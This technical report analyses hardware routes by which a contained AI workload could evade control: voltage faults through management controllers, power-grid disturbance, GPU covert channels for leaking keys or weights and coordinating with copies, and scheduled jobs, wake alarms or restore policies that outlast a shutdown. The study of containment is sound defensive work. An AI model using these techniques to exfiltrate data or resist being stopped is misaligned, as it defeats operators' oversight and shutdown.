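A server's voltage regulator is usually a separate chip on the board. The processor controls it, but on many boards the regulator is also connected to a management bus that the board's management controller can use. Chen and Oswald studied a common Supermicro board whose controller accepted modified firmware because the updates had no proper signature. Logging in to the controller over the network required a password, but software with root privileges on the host could use an internal connection without a password, and could also add or change the controller's passwords.

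Chen and Oswald attacked SGX again by using the controller to lower the processor's voltage. Intel's update didn't stop the attack because it had disabled a different interface, and SGX attestation doesn't cover the controller's firmware. The attack caused 194 faults in 253 attempts over about nine hours, and 66 of those faults revealed an RSA private key.

Raising the voltage can also destroy a processor. The Xeon tested had a specified maximum of 1.52 V, but it was possible to apply a pulse of about 2.84 V for roughly a millisecond. Two such pulses permanently destroyed the processor. The experiment was repeated on only one other Xeon.

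On an ASRock board, software with root privileges could switch off the processor's regulator. The administrator couldn't undo this remotely, because restarting the server through the controller only caused an endless boot loop, so someone had to disconnect the power by hand.

Chen and Oswald attacked processors, but accelerator cards can connect to the same management bus. They point out that a connected card with compromised firmware could send commands to the processor's regulator. On the Supermicro board, this connection was off by default.

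In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the management controller software that AMI supplies to many server makers. An attacker could bypass the login on the controller's remote interface, either over the network or from the host. Eclypsium warned that the attacker could then install malicious firmware or put the server into a reboot loop that its owner couldn't stop. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, and in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws known to be exploited. AMI released a fix, but each server maker then had to build it into its own updates.

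An attacker who takes over the controller can undermine this kind of shutdown without causing voltage faults. The controller's normal remote functions are enough to restart a server that the operator has just shut down, or to lock the operator out before the next attempt. Chen and Oswald didn't test this, but it follows from the controller's purpose. A workload can't send commands after its host has stopped, so restarting the server would require an accomplice on the network or malicious code already in the controller's firmware. Opening the breaker also stops the controller.

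### Disturbing the supply by varying the load

A workload can also disturb the power supply without access to any power setting. Le Gonidec and colleagues describe a small-scale version in chips that combine a processor with reprogrammable circuits. An attacker configures some of those circuits to draw a lot of power and switches them on and off at the resonant frequency of the chip's power wiring. This makes the voltage dip, which causes errors in the neighboring processor. Researchers have used such errors to attack encryption running on the processor.

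*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) investigated whether an ordinary cloud customer could do something similar to a whole data centre's power system. Its program alternates between heavy calculation and near-idleness, and needs no special privileges. On six NVIDIA GPU models, it made power swing by 103 to 248 W at frequencies of 1,500 to 6,000 Hz. An A100's power swung by 135 W at 5,000 Hz. Hiding the swings inside the training of a small language model made them larger but slower and harder to control.

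The way servers draw power can amplify a disturbance. Their power supplies keep power steady, so when the voltage drops, the current rises. A server drawing 2,250 W takes 10 A at 225 V and 11.5 A at 195 V, and the extra current pulls the voltage down further. Ji and colleagues confirmed that power stays nearly steady in a room with about 100 GPUs, where moving the supply between those two voltages changed the power by only about 1%. They also tested a real solar inverter, which converts the output of solar panels to alternating current, and found that it was especially sensitive to disturbances at certain high frequencies.

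They then ran the attack on an 8 kW test system with six GPUs, an inverter, household appliances and an uninterruptible power supply. The servers' own power supplies absorbed much of the rapid variation. But the uninterruptible power supply converted some of the disturbance into slower fluctuations, and the ripple in its internal voltage rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the recommended limit.

The more severe results come from simulation. Ji and colleagues modelled a 1 MW local power system that got 90% of its power from sources such as solar panels, with 1,000 GPUs varying their load in perfect unison. Harmonic distortion, the strength of unwanted frequencies in the current relative to the main one, reached 46.8%, against a guideline of 13%. The system's damping ratio fell to −0.27, and a negative ratio means that oscillations grow instead of dying away.

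Ji and colleagues overstate the effect of 46.8% distortion by interpreting it as nearly half the current doing no useful work. Currents at different frequencies combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is √(1 + 0.468²), or about 1.10 times the useful current. The simulated load also looks too severe. In the formula as printed, power swings between 250 kW and −150 kW, which would require the GPUs to feed power back into the supply. A thousand of the RTX 3090s they measured would swing by about 204 kW, roughly half the simulated 400 kW.

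Another simulation, of the European transmission grid, ended with 81% of the load disconnected. The initial disturbance equaled 2% of the system's load, so the result is weak evidence of what one customer with 1,000 GPUs could do.

A local outage is more plausible, because distorted current heats equipment and can trip its protection. The outage would threaten other customers and services that must stay up. It would also stop the attacker's GPUs, so it is a poor way for an AI system to keep itself running.

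### Defences

Chen and Oswald recommend voltage regulators whose circuits cap the voltage at a level that no command could raise. This cap would protect processors from destruction even if an attacker controlled the management controller.

A fixed minimum voltage is less useful because the lowest safe voltage depends on the clock speed. In the earlier example, 0.806 V would be enough at 1.8 GHz, and 1.98 GHz is safe at 1.031 V. Running at 1.98 GHz on 0.806 V causes faults, although both values are within their normal ranges. Qiu and colleagues therefore propose that circuits in the GPU enforce safe pairs of voltage and clock speed. These pairs vary between chips of the same model and change with temperature and age, so the designer has to leave a margin and give up some energy savings.

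Le Gonidec and colleagues compare several other defences, all developed for processors:

| Defence | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Locking the software interface to the regulator | Loses possible energy savings, about 11% in one study | Leaves other routes to the regulator open |
| Kernel software that repeatedly checks the settings | Programs run 0.28% slower | A fault could occur between checks |
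| A small coprocessor that approves each change | 10.5 mW per coprocessor | Needs new hardware |
| Extra checks inside the protected program | Programs run 148% slower | Misses about 1% of faults |

The coprocessor is the most attractive of these for an operator who thinks the workload might take over the host, because the host's operating system can't switch the coprocessor off. Locking the interface is much easier on existing machines, and the operator can confirm the lock through attestation if the platform reports the setting.

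The management controller needs its own protection. Supermicro had already designed its next generation of boards when Chen and Oswald reported the problem. Those boards check signatures on controller firmware and block direct commands to the management bus. On the model Chen and Oswald tested, the processor also has no connection to the regulator's management interface. A separate management network is also worthwhile because it keeps other customers and most outside attackers away from the controller's login page, but it would not have stopped *PMFault*, which could use the internal connection from the host. An operator who distrusts the workload should disable that connection or restrict what it can do.

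Ji and colleagues recommend batteries, supercapacitors and filters to absorb rapid load swings before they reach the wider power system. Legitimate training jobs also cause large swings, so Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA have jointly proposed smoothing them in software, in the GPU and through energy storage in the rack. A hostile workload could leave out the software smoothing, so only smoothing outside the workload's control counts as a security measure.

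Ordinary monitoring is too slow to show the fastest power swings. In tests by Ji and colleagues, a rack's power meter gave one reading per second, NVIDIA's monitoring interface gave 450 per second, and the management controller gave 1,000 per second. Tracking a 6,000 Hz swing requires more than 12,000 readings per second. A detector using the ordinary readings caught the attack only some of the time. It did much better with sensors that picked up electromagnetic signals from the power line and the GPU's voltage regulator.

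## Side channels and covert channels across isolation boundaries

Sensors on a power line can reveal what a GPU is doing, as Ji and colleagues' detector showed. A neighbouring workload can often get this information too, using only a clock. Two workloads that can't read each other's memory still slow each other down if they share a cache, a link or a queue, and each can measure the slowdown by timing its own work. Page tables and the IOMMU don't prevent this, because neither workload accesses the other's data.

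An observer who learns about an unwitting victim this way is using a side channel. For example, a rival customer might work out which language model a company is running. In a covert channel, two programs cooperate. The sender keeps the shared part busy to send a 1 and leaves it idle to send a 0, while the receiver times its own work to read the bits.

Covert channels matter more than side channels for containment. The victim of a side channel leaks only what its normal behaviour gives away, usually as a faint pattern that the observer must train a classifier to recognise. A contained AI system trying to get data out can choose what to send, use the part of the chip that gives the clearest signal, and repeat anything that gets lost. It still needs a receiver, which could be an accomplice's program in the next partition or another copy of the same model with internet access.

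MIG gives each partition of a GPU its own compute units, cache and memory, but four studies have each found a resource that partitions still share.

### The translation cache

A GPU keeps recent address translations in three levels of cache. Zhang, Allen and colleagues found in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023) that all partitions of an A30 or A100 share the last level. NVIDIA hasn't published the design of these caches, so the team inferred it by changing page-table entries in GPU memory and checking whether the GPU still used the old translation.

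To signal, the sender fills part of the shared cache, which pushes out translations the receiver was using. The receiver's next memory accesses then take more than 1,250 clock cycles instead of under 850, a gap wide enough to read with few errors. On an A30 with two partitions, Zhang and colleagues sent 8 KB of random data ten times at 31,470 bits per second, and on average 0.21% of the bits were wrong. At 17,520 bits per second, there were no errors.

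The channel reached about the same speed on a commercial cloud that rented out MIG partitions. It still carried more than 25,000 bits per second while the GPU was training a neural network.

Ordinary programs rarely use the last level of the translation cache because the levels above it already hold most of the translations they need. A victim therefore leaks less through it than a deliberate sender can transmit. Even so, in a preliminary test, the team identified with 100% accuracy which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbour was running.

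### Memory clocks and the link to the host

*Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines the parts of a GPU outside its compute units. One of the channels it describes uses dynamic voltage and frequency scaling. The memory of an RTX 3080 desktop card runs at 405 MHz when the card is idle and at 9,251 MHz when it has work. Even an empty GPU program raises the memory clock, so a sender can control how long it stays high. The receiver reads the clock speed through NVIDIA's monitoring library, which needs no administrator rights.

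The memory-clock channel carried half a bit per second. The team used it to send the word "cat", which takes about 42 seconds at that rate. Dividing the memory between customers would not help, because all of it runs on the same clock. But the two programs shared the card through Multi-Process Service, which isolates them much less than MIG does, and the RTX 3080 doesn't support MIG. The team did not test whether the memory clock carries a signal between MIG partitions.

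The link to the host did leak information between MIG partitions. Miao and colleagues split an A100 into seven partitions and timed how long one of them took to copy data from the host. The time rose roughly in line with the number of partitions that were copying. A sender that copied data for a 1 and paused for a 0 reached 6,800 bits per second, with 3.3% of the bits wrong.

The same link also leaks information about some unwitting victims. If a model is too big for its partition, the software keeps moving weights between the host and the GPU, and the pattern of traffic depends on the model. The team used that pattern to identify, with 93.75% accuracy, which of 12 language models a neighbour was running. A model that fits in GPU memory uses the link far less and would be much harder to recognise.

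### Memory barriers on the H100

With the H100, NVIDIA introduced a second generation of MIG, which it intends to support confidential computing. Gu, Levine and colleagues report in *Behind Bars* (2026) that NVIDIA says this generation no longer leaks through the translation cache. They tested whether the divided cache on the new chips keeps partitions apart.

Partitioning mostly isolates the GPU's caches. A program in one partition could not push another partition's data out of the cache. But a memory barrier in one partition causes activity in the caches of all the others. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones start. The first sign of this activity came from NVIDIA's profiler, which reported tens of thousands of cache requests from a program that did nothing but count, as long as another partition was launching GPU programs.

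Cloud companies can switch the profiler off, so Gu and colleagues looked for an effect they could time. They found one kind of read instruction that took about 0.7% longer, or roughly ten clock cycles, when a neighbour was issuing barriers. By issuing many of these reads at once, the receiver could pick up 1,570 bits per second.

On the H100, every launch of a GPU program triggers barriers, and one run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, involves about 19,000 launches. The timing of those launches differs between models, and an observer could identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running with about 94% accuracy. When the victim handled one request at a time, the observer could also determine the exact number of tokens in answers of 30 to 100 tokens with 97.4% accuracy. When the victim batched several requests, the observer could see a set of answer lengths but not which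 request each belonged to.

On the older A30 and A100, launching a program doesn't trigger a barrier, so the side-channel attacks on language models didn't work. The covert channel still worked, because a sender can issue barriers on purpose. An operator who tested only for leaks from ordinary workloads would have missed it.

NVIDIA asked for a three-month embargo on the findings, which ended in October 2025. Gu and colleagues ran their tests before the release of the driver that combines MIG with confidential mode, so they could not check whether that combination also leaks.

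### Page-migration counters on the GH200

NVIDIA's GH200 connects a CPU and a Hopper GPU so that GPU programs can read the host's memory directly. This is slower than reading the GPU's own memory, so the chip counts the GPU's accesses to each 2 MB region of host memory. When a count reaches 256, the driver moves the page being accessed to the GPU's memory. *PAGE404* shows that the GH200 has only 256 of these counters and that all MIG partitions share them.

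A receiver can use this by accessing one of its pages until the count is just below the threshold, then pausing. If the sender does nothing, the receiver's last few accesses trigger the move, and the receiver notices because the page becomes faster to read. If the sender has used enough memory during the pause to take over the counter, the count starts again and the page stays where it is. Each attempt carries one bit. The researchers sent 10,000 random bits at about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. Using two groups of counters at once raised the rate to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%.

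They found another channel in the driver, which all the partitions also share. A neighbour that keeps the driver busy delays the receiver's page moves. The channel worked in only about half of the runs, and in those it carried 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors.

The delays also reveal information about unwitting neighbours' workloads. A classifier identified, with up to 94% accuracy, which of 20 language models was running. A classifier trained on one cloud provider's GH200 and used on another's was right 72% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. For one small model, the researchers could estimate how many tokens it had processed to within about five.

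The researchers could even distinguish between 25 programs running only on the processor, with up to 89% accuracy. Their explanation is less convincing than the result, because it relies on a lock that protects a process's own memory map, and it isn't clear why a separate customer's process would delay access to that lock.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue. It said the leak is coarse and that untrusted customers don't share NVLink, the fast connection the GH200 uses between processor and GPU. The researchers replied that the attack doesn't require sender and receiver to share a physical NVLink connection, and that contention in the driver can cause visible delays even between customers on different GH200 chips.

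An observer can learn the name of an unwitting neighbour's model or the length of an answer, but not the text, so "coarse" is a fair description of that leak. The researchers also sketch a finer attack that would count a victim's memory accesses to within 5%. A deliberate sender, however, can use the 8,500 bits per second to transmit any data, and "coarse" doesn't describe that. NVIDIA's other argument is about how customers use the chip today. It doesn't cover an operator who puts an untrusted AI agent in one partition and relies on MIG to contain it.

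### Separate GPUs and taking turns

Workloads on separate GPUs share no on-chip circuits, but the links between GPUs can still carry a signal. An attack called NVBleed sent about 70,000 bits per second between GPUs over NVLink by using traffic on the link to slow down other traffic. It ran on P100 and V100 GPUs, which are several generations old. *PAGE404* points out that attacks that depend on saturating a link are harder on newer hardware such as the GH200, whose connection carries 900 GB per second. This suggests the signal would be weaker on current multi-GPU servers, but only a test could show how much weaker.

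Workloads that take turns on one GPU can leave traces that other workloads can detect, even though they can't slow each other down by running at the same time. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, by Jin, Guo and Zhang, describes an attack on NVIDIA's vGPU system, in which several virtual machines use the same GPU for a few milliseconds at a time. The attacker fills the translation cache (TLB) during its own turn. On its next turn, it checks which entries are missing to learn which parts of memory the victim used in between.

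Jin and colleagues used this method to identify which web pages a virtual desktop user was viewing, with up to 91% accuracy. They also detected hidden opponents in the game *Counter-Strike 2*. Several large clouds rent out GPUs in this way. NVIDIA decided in March 2025 that the leak was not a bug, though it said newer GPUs would isolate the translation cache better.

### Power gating as a signal

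The wake-up delay of a power-gated block shows how recently it was used. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, 2025) reports this leak in Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix multiplication unit in each core of recent Xeon processors.

AMX powers down in stages that Intel had not documented. One multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles if the unit has just been in use. After increasingly long pauses, it takes 600, 6,000, 9,000 and finally 20,000 cycles, or around 10 microseconds. In tests, the stages appeared regardless of the clock speed, the processor's sleep settings, the power limit or the numbers being multiplied. They also appeared inside an SGX enclave. Intel confirmed the findings.

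The attack on AI models exploits designs that do less work on easy inputs. The team built a 24-layer transformer that stops after layer 12 if its confidence in its answer is high enough. Confidence tends to be higher on examples from the training data, so the model often stops early on them, and AMX then sits idle and starts to power down. The attacker submits text, runs one AMX multiplication on the same processor core and times it. A slow multiplication suggests that the model stopped early and that the text was probably in its training data.

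The attack was right 81% of the time about whether an example was in the training data. It identified 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. Someone could use such an attack to find out whether a company had trained on a particular medical record or copyrighted book. But the 81% is not a good guide to how much a large commercial model would leak, because the transformer tested was tiny, with layers only 256 numbers wide, and the method works only if a model uses AMX less for familiar inputs.

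The usual defence for a model like this is to pad the short path so that it takes as long as the full one, but padding failed here. Kalyanapu and colleagues could tell an image classifier's two paths apart with 99.72% accuracy even though both paths took practically the same time, because AMX was unused during the extra time on the short path.

Closing the leak costs either power or speed:

| Setting | Extra power | Extra running time |
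|---|---|---|
| AMX always on | Up to 12% | None |
| AMX cold before every use | None | 35% |
| Reset when the core switches programs, under 10 times a second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| The same reset, about 1,000 times a second | 11.6% | 30% |

Resetting at each switch looks like the best choice for most servers. However, *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same title as the earlier paper, reports that the reset closes the attacks on AI models but leaves a slower remote attack open. That attack combines AMX with Spectre, a well-known processor flaw, and reads memory over a network at about one bit every 15 seconds. A June 2024 firmware update from Lenovo removes only the deepest power stages. According to the follow-up, the update partly protects against the remote attack but doesn't stop the local ones.

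AMX is part of a processor, so none of this shows that a discrete GPU leaks in the same way. The follow-up does not establish whether even other accelerators built into processors do. In Xue and Huang's simulated AI chip, no block takes longer than 60 cycles to wake, compared with 20,000 for AMX, so a leak there would be much fainter. It might still be usable, because Gu and colleagues built a working channel from a difference of about ten cycles. Researchers would have to test each GPU model by leaving its blocks idle for different lengths of time and measuring the wake-up delay, ideally from a neighbouring partition.

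### What a slow channel can carry

All of these channels are very slow by data centre standards, but how well that protects a secret depends on the secret's size. The weights of a large model might take up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. At 8,500 bits per second, sending them would take about 30 years, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take 0.03 seconds.

| What the workloads share | Where tested | Bits per second | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 1 TB |
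|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation cache | MIG, A30 | 31,470 | 0.008 seconds | 8 years |
| Memory clock | Multi-Process Service, RTX 3080 | 0.5 | 8.5 minutes | 500,000 years |
| Link to the host | MIG, A100 | 6,800 | 0.04 seconds | 37 years |
| Memory barriers | MIG, H100 | 1,570 | 0.16 seconds | 160 years |
| Page-migration counters | MIG, GH200 | 8,500 | 0.03 seconds | 30 years |
| NVLink | Separate GPUs, P100 and V100 | About 70,000 | 0.004 seconds | 3.6 years |

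Errors slow the channels down a little. Gu and colleagues estimate the useful rate by multiplying the raw rate by 1 − H(e), where e is the fraction of wrong bits and

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

For the GH200's counters, e is 0.015 and H(e) is about 0.11, which leaves roughly 7,500 useful bits per second. The 1,570 in the table already includes this correction, but the other figures are raw rates. A sender could also send the key five times, which would take 0.15 seconds, and the receiver could almost always recover it by taking a majority vote on each bit.

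The secrets most at risk are therefore short ones, such as encryption keys, passwords and access tokens. If an attacker already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a backup, a leaked 256-bit key is enough to decrypt the whole terabyte, and the 30 years become irrelevant.

At 8,500 bits per second, the channel can also send a 3,000-character page of text in about three seconds. An AI system could use the channel to pass on a confidential prompt, or to coordinate with another copy of itself that the operator believes is isolated from it. In an hour, the channel carries 3.8 MB, enough for the source code of a fair-sized program.

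Large models are safer, but not completely. Leaking the 14.9 GB model that Vadari loaded on an H100 would take 162 days, which is within the working life of a server. The table also assumes a single channel. A workload running on 1,000 GPUs, with a receiver next to it on each one, could send a different part of the weights through each channel and cut the 30 years to 11 days. Somebody should notice that many well-placed receivers, but the operator of a large cluster should still multiply the rate for one chip by the number of chips before deciding that the weights are safe.

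### Defences

Many defences against side channels assume that the victim wants to keep its secret and will cooperate in protecting it. A contained workload that is trying to send information through a covert channel will not cooperate, so the operator can rely only on defences it controls.

| Defence | Effect on leaks from an unwitting victim | Effect on a deliberate sender | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
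| A whole chip for each workload | Removes leaks inside the chip | The same | Unused capacity |
| Clearing shared state between turns | Removes traces left behind | The same | Slower restarts |
| Constant timing in the workload's code | Helps in some cases | None | Much longer running time |
| Added noise | Makes patterns harder to recognise | Slows the channel | A spare partition, or lost speed |
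| Removing timers and counters | Closes some channels | The same | Less monitoring and profiling |

Allocating whole chips is the strongest of these. It removes the translation cache, the barriers and the migration counters as channels between customers, along with any similar leaks on the chip that nobody has found yet. Customers still share the host and its driver, the links between GPUs, and the power supply that Bit2Watt exploited. GATEBLEED's local attack requires the attacker and victim to share a processor core on the host, so customers should have separate cores as well. The drawback of allocating whole chips is that a chip that might have served seven customers serves one.

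Clearing shared state works when workloads take turns, because resetting AMX or emptying the translation cache leaves the next program nothing to measure. It does not help when partitions run at the same time, because the delays happen while both are working. Simultaneous partitions need to share less of the hardware. *PAGE404* proposes giving each partition its own counters and isolating its use of the driver, and NVIDIA's reported fix to the translation cache on Hopper suggests that this kind of repair is possible, at least in a new generation of chips. The link to the host is harder to divide. Giving each partition a fixed share would close the channel, but Miao and colleagues expect it to reduce throughput, since other partitions could not use an idle share.

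Constant timing, long used in cryptography, means writing a program so that it does the same operations whatever its data. It can make AI models far slower. Many language models contain separate sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Kalyanapu and colleagues give the example of a model that runs 2 of its 16 experts at a time, which would have to run all 16 and could take up to eight times as long. Merging many short GPU programs into a few long ones slows the model less, and helps against the barrier attack because there are fewer launches to observe. But an agent that writes its own GPU programs can ignore both rules.

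Noise slows the channel but doesn't close it. When two other programs were launching GPU work 3,000 times a second, the barrier channel's rate on the H100 fell from 1,570 bits per second to 770. Sending a 256-bit key would then take a third of a second instead of a sixth. To use noise as a defense, an operator would have to give up a spare partition to a program that issues barriers at random, which is a large sacrifice for little protection. The noise would do more to protect victims that leak information unintentionally, because their patterns are fainter to begin with.

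Removing timers and counters is worth doing where it is easy. Restricting NVIDIA's monitoring library to administrators would block the memory-clock channel as Miao and colleagues built it. It would not affect the faster channels, because their receivers time their own work and any program on a GPU can read the clock register. Making clocks less precise helps only if they advance in very large steps. Chrome already limits web pages to steps of 5 microseconds, and Kalyanapu and colleagues calculate that hiding the AMX delays would take steps of 10 microseconds.

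Operators can't rely on detecting these channels in use either. Three published attack detectors caught GATEBLEED only 6% to 10% of the time, even after retraining, but caught the older attacks in the same test at least 63% of the time. MIG also gives each GPU partition its own performance counters, so a detector that reads them in one partition probably won't detect an attacker in another. Monitoring would have to run on the host, across all partitions.

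An operator who can't close a channel can still control what is able to receive data through it. If everything that shares hardware with a contained workload is either trusted or equally cut off from the outside, leaked data shouldn't reach anyone who could use it. This scheduling rule costs less than new hardware, but it has to cover the whole server and any GPUs linked to it, and it is only as reliable as the software that assigns the jobs. Keys need separate protection. An operator can keep them in a separate service that does the signing or decryption and returns only the result, so the workload never has a key to leak.

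## Whether sleep and idle states can stop an AI workload

An operator who suspects that a workload is leaking data will want to stop it. A status page that shows the accelerator as idle or asleep can look like proof that the workload has stopped, but "the accelerator is asleep" may mean any or all of six things:

- Computation has ceased.
- The workload could not have prevented the chip from going to sleep.
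- The workload cannot cause the chip to wake.
- The workload's state is lost, or locked so that nobody can use it without permission.
- The operator can verify all of this without relying on anything the workload might control.
- No copy of the workload is running elsewhere.

For an ordinary program, stopping computation is usually enough, because the program won't try to start again. An operator who wants to stop an AI agent that can write and run code needs all six.

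### Five power states compared

The table shows how far each claim holds in five states, from an idle chip to a server with no mains power. In the D3cold device state, the accelerator has no supply voltage.

| Claim | Idle chip | Chip with gated blocks | Accelerator in D3cold | Server on standby power | Mains disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation has ceased | Until the next launch | Only in the gated blocks | On the accelerator, not on the host | Yes, except in the management controller and similar parts | Yes |
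| The workload could not prevent it | No | No | No, if it can keep a program open on the GPU | Only if the command bypassed the host's operating system | Yes |
| The workload cannot cause waking | No | No | No, if it can still run on the host | Only if every wake source is out of its reach | Yes, until the mains returns |
| State is lost or locked | No | Mostly not | Lost on the chip, but GPU memory may have its own supply | Lost from memory, kept on disk | Lost from memory, kept on disk |
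| The operator can verify it independently | Only that power is low at that moment | No, the blocks switch too fast | With a meter on the card's own supply | With a meter outside the server | By inspection or with a meter |
| No copy runs elsewhere | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

In the first three states, software on the host can reactivate the accelerator, and an agent's code often runs on the host.

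Shutting a server down to standby power is a much better way to stop a workload, because the host is off as well as the accelerator. But the management controller and often the network card still have power, and either can start the machine again. Disconnecting the mains turns those off too, but it leaves the disks intact, and one machine's power state cannot show what is running on another.

A workload can keep an NVIDIA GPU out of D3cold by opening a CUDA session and leaving it idle. A workload running under an ordinary account has a harder time preventing the whole server from being suspended, because Linux freezes running programs first. But according to an older NVIDIA manual, the driver's default method can't support suspend while a program is using advanced CUDA features. An alternative method supports this, but it depends on a shell script and several service files that the administrator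 installs on the host. An agent with root (administrator) privileges could edit the script to make every suspend attempt fail, and one of the service files makes the driver resume immediately after a failed attempt.

The ACPI power standard includes an override that forces the machine off when someone holds down the power button for more than four seconds, whatever the operating system is doing. The management controller can also force the machine off remotely.

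### A job that starts at night

Suppose a company lets a coding agent use one H100 on a shared server through an ordinary user account that can run GPU programs. In the afternoon, the agent adds a job to the host's scheduler, the standard service that starts programs at set times. At 6 p.m. an engineer checks the GPU, sees that it is idle and drawing 72 W, and goes home.

At 2 a.m. the scheduler starts the job, which opens a CUDA session. This raises the GPU's power to about 122 W. The job loads a model from disk, and the GPU then works at, say, 600 W until 5 a.m., when the job saves its results to disk and closes the session. When the engineer returns at 8 a.m., the GPU is idle and drawing 72 W again.

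All the protections worked. The page tables kept the program inside its own memory, the IOMMU allowed only the transfers that the driver had requested, and the GPU's firmware had valid signatures. None of them restricted work at night. The GPU was idle at 6 p.m. because no program had sent it work, and being idle did not prevent it from accepting new work. The agent need not have been hostile, since running long jobs at quiet hours is good practice on a shared machine.

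The two checks missed the job because each showed only one moment. Over those 14 hours, the GPU used 2.6 kWh, while an idle one would have used about 1.0 kWh, so an energy meter would have revealed the job, but only after it had run. To prevent the job, the engineer would have had to withdraw the account's permission to use the GPU. That restriction is a setting on the host, so it holds only while the agent remains an ordinary user.

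If the engineer had suspended the whole server at 6 p.m., the job could not have started at 2 a.m. unless something had woken the machine.

### What can wake a machine

A workload can't run while its machine is asleep, so it can't start a wake-up then. But it can arrange one beforehand, or something that is still running can wake the machine.

The simplest way to wake a sleeping machine is a clock alarm, which a program with root privileges can set on Linux. An agent that had gained root privileges could therefore schedule both a job and the alarm that wakes the machine to run it.

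A network packet can also wake a sleeping server. Many servers support Wake-on-LAN, in which the network card stays on standby power and wakes the machine when it receives a packet containing the card's address 16 times in a row. The standard packet carries no signature, so any machine on the same local network that knows the address can send it. If the administrator has left the feature on, a second copy of the agent on a neighbouring server could wake the first copy's host.

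The management controller can start a server at any time, and an outside attacker might exploit its known flaws to do the same. It also usually stores a power-restore policy, which sets whether the server stays off or starts automatically when power returns. Software with root privileges on the host can often change this policy through the internal connection to the controller. Before anyone cut the power, a workload could therefore set the server to start automatically. When a technician later closed the breaker, the server would boot and run whatever start-up jobs were on its disk. Nobody appears to have tested this with an AI system, but every step uses an ordinary function of the machine.

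An operator who relies on sleep for safety has to control who can set an alarm, send a wake-up packet or change the restore policy as strictly as they control who can log in. Disabling unused wake sources in the operating system helps only partly, because a workload that takes over the operating system can enable them again.

### Attacks on sleep and waking in other devices

Sleep can also weaken the evidence that an operator uses to check a machine afterwards. The clearest example involves the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in most PCs and servers that records which software the machine started with. Before each program runs, the machine sends the program's hash, m, to the TPM, which updates a register, R:

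R(new) = H(R(old), m)

After three programs, the register holds H(H(H(0, m₁), m₂), m₃), where H is a hash function. Nobody can work out a value of m that would turn a bad record into a good one, so malware can't clean up the register once the malware is running. Only a restart should set the register back to 0.

In suspend-to-RAM, the TPM loses power. The operating system should first command it to save its registers, and the firmware should command it to restore them on waking. *A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) showed that on ordinary hardware, an attacker who controls the operating system can skip the save and then forge a register's value. On waking, the TPM has nothing to restore, and the firmware on affected machines lets it start again from 0. The attacker's altered software, still in main memory, sends the TPM the hashes of the original programs, m₁, m₂ and m₃, and the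 register ends up with the value it would have on an untampered machine.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2018-6622* (2018) traces the flaw to firmware makers' realistic reading of an obscure part of the TPM standard. It lists remote attestation among the features the attack defeats, so a verifier that checked the machine after it woke could receive a clean report from a compromised system. The US Department of Defense uses TPMs for device identification and encryption (Loeb, *Exploitable Flaws Found in Trusted Platform Module 2.0*, 2018). The repair was slow because different hardware needed separate firmware patches.

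The conference talk *Finally, I Can Sleep Tonight* attributes this kind of weakness to security devices losing power during sleep. The machine has to set them up again on waking, and an attacker can interfere with the set-up without touching the hardware. Another talk, *I Don't Want to Sleep Tonight*, describes an attack on Intel TXT, a feature that checks software as it launches. Firmware also replays a stored script of settings to wake the machine quickly, which gives attackers another target.

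*Evil Never Sleeps* (Classen et al., 2022) showed that an iPhone's Bluetooth and other wireless chips can keep running after the owner shuts the phone down, so that the owner can still find it if it is lost. The Bluetooth chip did not check signatures on its firmware, so someone who already had privileged access to the phone could load malware that ran on the chip while the phone was off. A software update could not remove the feature because it was built into the hardware.

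Both cases are analogies, since TPMs and phone radios are very different from GPUs, and data-centre servers rarely use suspend-to-RAM. Nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on the sleep cycle of a data-centre accelerator. Like a server on standby power, however, the iPhone keeps a small processor running after the main one has stopped.

### What an accelerator keeps through sleep and reset

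A model's weights can survive when an NVIDIA GPU sleeps, but the driver's settings do not always show where the weights are. An older NVIDIA manual lists a bug on newer Linux kernels that made the driver ignore the threshold for keeping data in GPU memory. During the lighter form of suspend, the driver always copied the data to main memory instead, so an investigator who trusted the setting would have looked for the model in the wrong place.

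The Linux kernel documentation describes a chain of signature checks on GPU firmware when Hopper and Blackwell GPUs start up, but does not discuss suspend or resume. A GPU that has lost all power should go through the same checks when it wakes, but they would not cover the workload's data. NVIDIA's older manual mentions no encryption of the saved memory file and no check that the file is unchanged when the driver copies it back. Someone who controlled the host might therefore be able to alter a model or its programs while the GPU was off.

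Even without tampering, resuming a workload defeats the purpose of stopping it, because the workload continues from the point it had reached. A full reset is better because it discards unfinished work on the GPU, but it leaves the settings stored on the GPU's board and the data on the host's disks in place. A freshly reset GPU with signed firmware will still run the same model if the host reloads that model.

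### What an AI workload adds

The attacker in the TPM study was a person with privileges on the host. An AI agent might obtain those privileges itself, leave files that restart its work, or continue on another machine. The 2026 evidence about such agents comes from tests and incidents that did not involve accelerator power states. Operators can use it to judge how capable an attacker they should plan for, but it doesn't show that any AI system has resisted being put to sleep.

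Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in December. Two OpenAI models took administrative control of part of a hardened, simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The faster model typically needed about 15 hours. An agent would need roughly this level of control to set alarms, edit suspend scripts and schedule jobs on other machines. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no people or AI systems were defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The results don't show how an agent would fare against an alert operator.

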